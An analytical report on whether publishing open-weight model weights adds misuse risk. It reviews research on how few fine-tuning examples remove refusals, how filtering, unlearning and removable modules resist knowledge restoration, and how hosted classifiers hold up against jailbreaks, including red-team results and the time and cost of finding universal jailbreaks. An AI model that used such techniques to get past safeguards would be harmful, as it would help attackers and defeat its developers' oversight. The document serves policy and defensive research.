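Lack of skill protects against misuse less than lack of motive does, because people can easily download copies that others have already altered. Casper and colleagues point out that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. But a shopkeeper who uses a model to answer customers' emails has no use for a version that helps with malware, however easy it is to find. The added risk therefore depends less on the average user's skill than on how many people already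 want to do harm and need help to do it.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their providers control and monitor use. A release could then add some risk even if the released model were too weak to help directly with an attack, which the simple threshold argument does not account for.

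### A framework from an open-weight developer

The most detailed version of the conditional view is the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. It is a joint work of Concordia AI and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Z.AI has an interest in being able to keep publishing weights, so it is notable that the framework asks for a stricter standard for open releases than for hosted ones. It covers only models near the frontier and judges them on four dimensions:

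- The deployment environment is the setting in which people run the model, including the rules that apply there and any oversight.
- A threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer.
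- Enabling capability is what the model can do towards a particular harm once its safeguards are gone.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. Checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA are one example.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release would create more danger than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the four together instead of setting a separate cutoff for each.

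Those who ask for a wider safety margin for open releases argue that a hosted model's safeguards reduce the risk and that people can improve a downloaded model. Suppose a hosted model becomes too dangerous at 70 points on a test of hacking ability. If fine-tuning could add 10 points to a downloaded copy, an open-weight model that scores 60 at release already needs the same treatment as a hosted model that scores 70. The limit for the open-weight model would be lower still because it also lacks the hosted service's safeguards.

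Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected, and its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. GLM-5.2's weights were already public by then, so a well-resourced team might have made much of the same gain by training it further. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed that possibility.

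The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of models in the green zone, which includes a model only if the risk is acceptable even for altered versions. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted access for models in the yellow zone and would suspend the release of those in the red zone. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, it is up to hosting platforms and the people defending against its misuse to respond.

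Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside anyone's control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than hosting does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. That is reasonable given the current evidence, but new evidence would be slow to appear because nobody monitors most private copies. One reason to expect some effect, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that businesses that build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, which may include an ability to get around monitoring.

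### One small model and one very large one

Open-weight models vary widely in size. *Beyond the Binary* reports that among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in mid-2025, some were about 400 times as large as others. The gap is even wider between Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with about 3 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page.

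The small model knows much less about technical subjects. In *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026), which tests a harmless subject, it answered 57.6% of questions correctly, the lowest score of 32 open-weight models. The best of them, GLM-4.7, scored 98.6%. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later and is close to the best closed models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the model may be less able to help with an attack than its score would lead you to expect. A skilled team might be able to restore some of that ability.

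The other dimensions mostly point the opposite way. Llama 3.2 3B takes up around 6 gigabytes, so all four kinds of user can run it on an ordinary laptop without being monitored. Very few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves, so most will use it in a company's data centre, where the company can see what they do. Altering it takes a professional team or something close to one.

Resilience is the hardest to judge. Spam filters and bank checks stop some of the fraud a small model could help with, and software updates and backups limit the damage from hacking that a large model could help with. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well most such measures work against AI-enabled harm, so a developer who relies on them is partly guessing.

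For an attack that needs expert knowledge, the small model adds little risk, because people gain almost nothing by using it without controls. It may still be good enough to write scam messages. Kimi K3.1 Pro could add much more risk, depending partly on whether its size keeps people from misusing it.

### How much of a barrier hardware is

Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro with the same number of parameters, supports the point about computing power. It needs about 1.56 terabytes of memory, which the cloud company Thunder Compute says is far more than any single processor has. *Kimi K3 Self-Hosting vs API in 2026* (Maren, 2026) reports that the standard setup starts at eight top-end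 processors and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 for efficient service.

But people don't have to own the hardware to use the model. Thunder Compute lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $15 per million tokens it writes, both on Moonshot's own service and on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. At those prices, a session in which the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000 costs less than 14 cents. Other large open-weight models are as easy to access. Dataconomy reports that GLM-5.2 was available through the internet company Cloudflare and more than 20 third-party coding tools.

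An ordinary host still controls how its customers use the model and normally leaves the refusals intact. Hardware cost therefore does little to stop people from using a very large model, but it does more to stop them from using it privately and without refusals.

Hardware costs are a weaker barrier if even one host is willing to serve an altered copy. Suppose the machines cost $50 an hour and serve 200 customers at once. Each customer then pays 25 cents an hour, so only the host needs substantial resources. The host would have to advertise, though, which would also help the police find it. High hardware costs may therefore help less by pricing attackers out than by pushing misuse through a few companies that can be inspected or shut down. Tse and colleagues likewise want the platforms that distribute models, and the businesses that deploy them, to take over identity checks and monitoring.

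The cost of private use is also likely to fall. GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face already lists 37 compressed versions. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time (Dugan, 2026, *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*). A user's post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, proposes using this to run the model on old server parts instead of a cluster costing over $100,000. Such a machine would probably be slow, which would greatly hinder someone who wants to send a million scam messages but hardly affect someone who needs a few good answers about a weapon.

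### Saying in advance where the threshold lies

If nobody says beforehand which models are dangerous, the conditional view can fit any outcome. Its defenders can place a model above or below the danger threshold after seeing whether its release caused visible harm.

*Beyond the Binary* describes how, in 2025, Anthropic flagged its hosted model Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 then beat Opus 4 on combined scores from general benchmarks, and by that July there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. Perhaps R1 lacked the abilities that worried Anthropic, or Anthropic was being cautious, or not enough time had passed. Nobody had made a prediction that could distinguish between these explanations.

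Developers have made some progress since, but their thresholds remain vague. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with such policies. Meta, for example, commits to having validated safeguards in place before deploying a model that would "substantially contribute" to one of its threat scenarios. Meta set this condition in advance, but people can disagree about what counts as substantial. Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Thinking Machines has promised to publish the conditions under which it would stop a release, but did not include them when it set out its approach.

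Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet stated thresholds specific to open-weight models. They borrow their red lines from a general framework and say that open models should face a lower limit, but they don't say how much lower. Their threshold also changes with society's resilience. That makes sense, since better defences make the same model less dangerous, but it gives a developer another way to justify a release after the fact.

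The choice of test can also change how much scrutiny a model should get. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter measures for those well below it. GLM-5.3 belongs in the strictest category based on its CyberGym score, but arguably not based on its ExploitBench score. Z.AI reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known software flaws, narrowly ahead of Fable 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, more than 20 points behind both.

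Most developers don't collect the evidence that a threshold would require. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. Governments may not collect this evidence either. The US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

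To make the conditional view testable, a developer would have to name a harm, choose a test and publish the score at which it would withhold the weights. It would also have to test versions fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Finally, it would have to say what evidence would show that this threshold was wrong. The threshold was probably too low if models scoring well above it circulated for years without any rise in that harm, and it was too high if attackers used a model scoring below it to do serious damage that a hosted version would have prevented.

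## What people with the weights can remove or add

Whether a published model crosses a danger threshold depends partly on how people can change it after they download it. Making it stop refusing takes little training, and a few dozen examples can be enough. Adding knowledge that the developer kept out of its training takes much more text, which may be hard to get for some subjects. Teaching it a harmful skill it never had is probably harder still, though there is less evidence for this.

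### Why refusals come off easily

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, when it learns from trillions of tokens of text. The shorter refusal training that comes later changes how the model responds to certain requests far more than it changes what the model knows. A model that declines to discuss a nerve agent may still contain everything it learned about the chemistry, so someone who removes its refusals doesn't have to teach it the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes what fine-tuning typically adds as a "wrapper" on top of abilities that remain underneath.

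Unlearning, which tries to suppress the knowledge itself after pretraining, has mostly had the same weakness. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small number of relevant examples fully restored what unlearning had suppressed, while unrelated examples did not. Researchers who propose such defences often report that the defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams test them, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights).

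### How much the refusals were holding back

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much more useful a model becomes to a wrongdoer once its safeguards are gone. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they tested ten models from two open-weight families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested each model first as released and then with its safeguards removed.

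With the help of another model, the team wrote 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and measured how often a model answered them, which they call compliance. They also measured the model's accuracy on nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives a rough score for what the team calls "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores with and without safeguards.

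Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. With their safeguards removed, they complied with up to 95%, and their accuracy hardly changed, at about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. In one test, 51 examples were enough to remove the refusals.

The gap grew with model size in both families. Suppose a small model with 55% accuracy and a large one with 85% both comply with 4% of dangerous requests as released. They score 0.02 and 0.03, so they look about equally safe. If both comply with 95% after someone removes the safeguards, they score 0.52 and 0.81. A developer who tests only the released version would miss most of the difference between them.

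Removing refusals sometimes damages a model, but the damage is not a dependable obstacle. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals on answers to harmless trivia questions, with smaller losses in larger models. A second method, which required no training, left answer quality almost unchanged. Hardware was more of an obstacle. The largest Llama model was too big for the team's machine, which had eight high-end processors, until they compressed it.

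But only one person has to overcome that obstacle and share the result. Casper's count of about 7,000 models without safeguards on Hugging Face suggests that many people are willing to do this.

The score is only a proxy because Dombrowski and colleagues used harmless questions. Publishing dangerous ones with expert answers would itself be a risk, and they acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering those. The models they tested also had no protection designed to resist tampering. The safety gap shows how little a developer can rely on refusals after publishing the weights, but it doesn't measure the added risk of release, because a hosted model can be jailbroken too and usually has classifiers around it.

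### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid this weakness by leaving dangerous material out of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

Their filter worked in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list generated by another AI model. More than 90% of the documents weren't flagged and needed no further review. A small classifier then determined which of the flagged documents to exclude. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text.

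The filtered models scored close to chance on a format of the biology test that didn't show the answer options side by side. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They report that the filtered models resisted this and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

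Filtering also resisted accidental damage. Businesses often fine-tune a model on their own documents, which can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. When the team fine-tuned the models on unrelated encyclopedia text, the safeguards added after pretraining quickly stopped working, but the filtered models learned nothing more about biological threats.

But 300 million tokens is not much for a determined attacker. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, a run costs about $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can carry out 100 steps can almost certainly carry out thousands more.

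They expect the data to be the harder part. The collection they used has 24,453 documents, and its creators spent more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) supports this with unlearning experiments in which attackers who had the removed examples recovered far more than those who used indirect substitutes. A dangerous collection would presumably be harder to assemble than one that researchers designed to be fairly harmless. The people best able to assemble it may be experts who need little help from the model. This makes filtering more promising against amateurs than against a state weapons programme.

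### How much resistance filtering provides

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found filtering much easier to undo, at least by a different measure. In *DETER*, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on the rest. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed before it could predict the wording of unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model.

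With filtering alone, the largest model needed about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, roughly the length of one book. This is hard to compare with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* because Glarou and Jaggi's models were much smaller and medicine is a broader subject. A model may also learn the vocabulary and style of medical prose, and so predict it better, before it learns many facts. Still, the difference is large enough that a claim about how much fine-tuning a model resists means little without a description of the test.

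Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger defence. While a model was learning from the filtered text, they regularly adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The table gives the fine-tuning needed to undo each defence, in millions of tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
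|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression during pretraining became more effective as the models grew, and at the largest size, undoing it took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone. If this continued in much larger models, it would be a substantial improvement. But that fine-tuning still took only 2 million tokens, or about 20 books, and medical papers are easy to find.

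The *Deep Ignorance* models' slow recovery under attack is also not proof that the knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a change to the weights that took little compute, and left each model's answers the same, could erase the filtered model's advantage in one kind of attack. It could even make the unfiltered model the slower of the two to recover, although nobody had removed anything from that model's training data. The attack used only 293 steps, so the finding doesn't overturn the result for 10,000 steps, but it is a reason to test filtered models in more than one way.

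### Information the user supplies

A model can use dangerous information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to biology questions, and the models performed well. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely prevented this. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

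How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a document could also read it without the model. That is fair for a single passage, but a model might save an amateur a lot of work by finding and combining many passages. Human experts search their own field better than newcomers, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models. If so, a model that lacks the background knowledge would still be a worse assistant even when it can search, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

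Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour. Removing toxic text has not reliably stopped models from producing it, perhaps because being offensive takes no specialised knowledge. Even for facts, success depends on how the filtering is done, and Casper and colleagues cite a finding that the filtering used for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

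### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering produces one model with one set of gaps, so a vaccine laboratory gets the same restricted model as everyone else. A developer that wanted to offer several versions would have to train each separately, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have tested a way to produce several versions from a single training run.

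Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to concentrate sensitive knowledge in removable parts of a model. The developer adds a small module for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the virology module learns from it while the general weights are mostly frozen. The knowledge then collects in the module, which the developer can delete before releasing the model. The developer can keep or delete each module, so one training run with four modules produces a model with 16 possible configurations.

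In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. In a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and it barely reduced the model's general performance. Recovering the subject through fine-tuning was also about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never been trained on it. The team repeated the comparison in models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that the removed subjects were harder to recover in larger models.

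Modules may also cope better with imperfect labels. A developer can't identify every document about virology, and an ordinary filter lets the missed ones into the training data. The team simulated this by leaving half of the text unlabelled. On the removed subjects, the filtered model then did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. The modules seem to have absorbed much of the unlabelled text on their subjects.

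The fine-tuning in these tests was light, at about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of the ability, as with filtering. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they carried out tasks, and they haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 500 times the size of their largest model. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

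A developer could publish an open-weight model without the sensitive modules and offer the complete model to vetted customers through hosted access. This would reduce risk without requiring control over what people do with the download, because the published model would be less capable. But the developer has to be able to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, and Anthropic warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

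### Hacking data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Harmful and useful hacking skills are clearly entangled, because finding a flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it. Moonshot tried to separate the two in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model announced in October 2026.

Moonshot AI noticed that the model improved at exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

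Moonshot then compared the two builds on its own test, which gives a model three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software. The build trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. The cuts were the main difference between the two builds. They doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still very capable. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to Constantin, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement since then.

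The cuts did change K3.1 Pro's rank among open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, lower than the build without the cuts but higher than the released one. Moonshot can therefore argue that it avoided publishing the best open-weight hacking model, at least by its own measure.

No one, including Moonshot, appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability. It might, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 and Moonshot made the cuts only in the later stages, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking is probably still there. Security material is also much easier to obtain than a specialist collection on biological weapons. The main obstacle may be the cost of fine-tuning such a large model. Even full restoration might gain an attacker only those 9.5 percentage points.

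### Teaching a model a new skill

Restoring K3.1 Pro's hacking ability would mean recovering a skill its developer knows how to produce. But someone adding a skill that no version of the model had would have to find out what training works.

Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models that people had fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but this doesn't show how well these models work. Outside image generation, where modified open-weight models are already common tools for abuse, the clearest evidence of large gains comes from developers. Z.AI's further training of GLM-5.2 more than doubled its ExploitBench score, and Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3 without the data cuts nearly tripled its score on the company's own test. Moonshot wasn't trying to improve the model's hacking ability, and most of the training consisted of other tasks.

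These cases suggest that people can make a published model much more dangerous without training a new one from scratch. But both companies have experienced staff, large computing budgets and a stock of training tasks. An amateur with 51 examples can remove a model's refusals but can't realistically repeat what the companies did.

A capable group could probably add hacking skills to a model more easily than practical laboratory skills. A computer can check automatically whether an attack on software worked, so a model can practise thousands of times at little cost. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible is one of the few direct tests of adding either kind of skill.

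### How far this reduces the added risk

Keeping knowledge out of a model reduces the added risk by making the model without safeguards less helpful to attackers. In the earlier example, 1,000 people attempted an attack, a model without safeguards led to 100 more successes, and hosted safeguards would have prevented 90 of them. Suppose filtering removes nine-tenths of the model's help. The model without safeguards then leads to only 10 more successes. If hosted safeguards would still prevent 90% of those, publishing the weights adds 9 successful attacks instead of 90.

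That assumes nobody restores the knowledge. If 50 of the 1,000 people could restore all of it for their own use, publishing would add about 13 or 14 successful attacks, still far fewer than the 100 it would add without filtering. But if one of them shared the restored copy and everyone else used it, publishing would add all 100. The benefit of filtering therefore depends on both how hard the knowledge is to restore and how likely people are to share restored copies.

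People may share models retrained on dangerous subjects less readily than models without refusals, which have many innocent uses. Few people would have an innocent reason to publish a model retrained on biological weapons, and doing so would attract attention. Security professionals, however, would have good reasons to restore a model's hacking skills and share the result.

Filtering therefore looks most useful against amateurs in fields such as biology, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and the data to restore it is hard to collect. It will probably help less against hacking, and little against fraud or harassment, which require hardly any knowledge that a developer could remove. Even in biology, the evidence comes from models far smaller than those of most concern, and from tests of stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

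How much legitimate users lose also depends on how well the developer can separate the subjects. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability, but their filters discarded many harmless documents, and they warn that standard tests may miss some effects. In Glarou and Jaggi's models, suppressing medical knowledge also worsened answers to biology questions. A virologist may want the model for the very knowledge that is missing. A company checking its old software with Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a somewhat weaker tool than Moonshot could have given it, even though Moonshot argues that open models help such companies find flaws in their software.

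Some of these users can make up for the loss with the same methods an attacker would use. A university laboratory can give the model the relevant papers or fine-tune it on its own collection. A small clinic or a single programmer is less likely to have the data or the staff to do this, and may depend on a hosted service that offers the full model to vetted customers.

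## How well closed safeguards hold against jailbreaks

Publishing a model's weights adds little risk if people can already get the same help by jailbreaking the hosted version. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But the time needed to find one ranged from minutes to hours, and a model that is hard to misuse for one purpose can be easy to misuse for another.

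### What happens to a single request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of safeguards tested at Anthropic. If someone asks a hosted model how to make a chemical weapon, an input classifier reads the request before the model does. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because of its refusal training. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the text after every token and estimates whether the full answer will be harmful. When the estimate passes a set level, the system cuts the answer off.

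To train the classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals. Another model then writes example conversations based on the list, and the classifiers learn from these. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

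An attacker has to get past every layer with the same request. The request must look harmless to the input classifier but be clear enough for the model to understand, and the model must not refuse it. The answer must then look harmless to the output classifier and still be useful to the attacker. These demands conflict, because a heavy disguise makes the model's task harder. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that could evade Anthropic's older classifiers. An amateur would have trouble telling which answers were wrong.

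More capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice tests mostly about biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Losses were greater on questions that needed reasoning than on recall questions. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, Opus 4.6 lost 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore still do complicated work poorly, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on that.

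### How much the classifiers add

Refusal training does little against jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues assembled thousands of jailbreak attempts on questions about chemical weapons, keeping only those that worked on a model with no safeguards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them with its refusals alone and about 95% once classifiers were added.

Publishing the weights removes the classifiers, so on these figures about 17 times as many attempts would succeed against the downloaded model, even if nobody removed its refusals. Removing the refusals too would raise the success rate only from 86% to 100%. The ratio comes from an automated test, though, and a person who can learn from failed attempts would do better against the classifiers.

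OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports a similar pattern. Persistent experts could get the model itself to give forbidden help with biology, but a separate classifier identified the serious cases. The version OpenAI launched blocked all the severe jailbreaks that it had confirmed in testing.

Anthropic has also paid people to attack its classifiers, which is known as red-teaming. It invited 405 people to try an early prototype, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours trying (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant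 combined several jailbreaks to get answers to six questions in about the same detail as an unprotected model would give.

The prototype was far too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The improved classifiers in the chemical weapons test raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions, so the classifiers inconvenience students and chemists more than other users.

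Cunningham and colleagues later red-teamed four systems with much lower refusal rates. They counted a flaw as high-risk if exploiting it produced answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk flaws found | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
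| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 flaws in the previous generation were jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions, and they took 27 hours to find on average. So a system with the same basic design as the prototype could be broken once it let ordinary users through. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the production version. They found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours, and it did not work on all eight questions.

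The counts are too small to show how much safer each version is. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four flaws, but they found one in the production version. That is encouraging but could be partly luck. The drop in cost is much clearer, and comes from using a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity and running a full classifier on only about 5.5% of traffic. A company can more easily keep safeguards on when they are cheap and refuse only one request in 2,000.

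Some attackers are also stronger than paid volunteers. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. When Zhu and colleagues tried it on three Claude models, 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests got past the classifiers, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. All but a handful of the other jailbreaks in their study almost never got past the classifiers. The best classifiers seem to stop nearly all non-specialists but do little against specialists with the right tools.

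### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes because an existing public attack worked on it. Jailbreaking the second took over seven hours and required a new attack.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He called time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends on who is attacking and what they already know.

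| What the experts attacked | Approximate time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, biology | 10 minutes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Later of the two, biology | More than 7 hours | UK AI Security Institute |
| One model, biology | 5 hours | Davies |
| The same model, other harms | 10 minutes | Davies |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes to 5 hours | Davies |
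| GPT-5.5, hacking | 6 hours | OpenAI |

The GPT-5.5 figure is from 2026 and comes from OpenAI's account of the institute's test. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the changes worked. Six hours is still a long time for safeguards against hacking to hold, given that Davies's team had broken another model's safeguards outside biology in 10 minutes. At least one developer now seems to guard against hacking misuse about as heavily as the best-defended models were guarded against biological misuse in 2025.

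These differences come mostly from how much work developers put into their safeguards. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Developers have concentrated on biology, where the potential harm is extreme. The institute also thinks that subjects with fewer innocent uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate requests. Outside the areas that developers prioritise, some models answer harmful requests without any jailbreak.

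The institute found that open-weight models can be jailbroken much faster than well-defended closed ones. But they take about as long to jailbreak as closed models from less careful developers, or as well-defended models on less protected subjects. By this measure, keeping the weights private can add hours to the expert work needed for a jailbreak in biology and may add almost nothing for fraud. The measure doesn't count later fixes to the safeguards, which protect only the hosted version.

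### Uneven protection in 2025 and 2026

Even careful developers have come close to launching models with serious flaws in their safeguards. FAR.AI got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the problem before launch, according to FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). FAR.AI still rated those safeguards as stronger than the ones on o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

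Some developers are much further behind. In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 1,500 attacks on the leading hosted models of four companies. The requests covered two areas, hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in either area. The tests found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

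Timm and colleagues also estimated that someone with their tools, trying attacks at random, would spend about $58 to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost at more than $14,000, if random attempts would find one at all. Skill made a large difference where the safeguards were weak. Of 500 attacks that an experienced red-teamer put together, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

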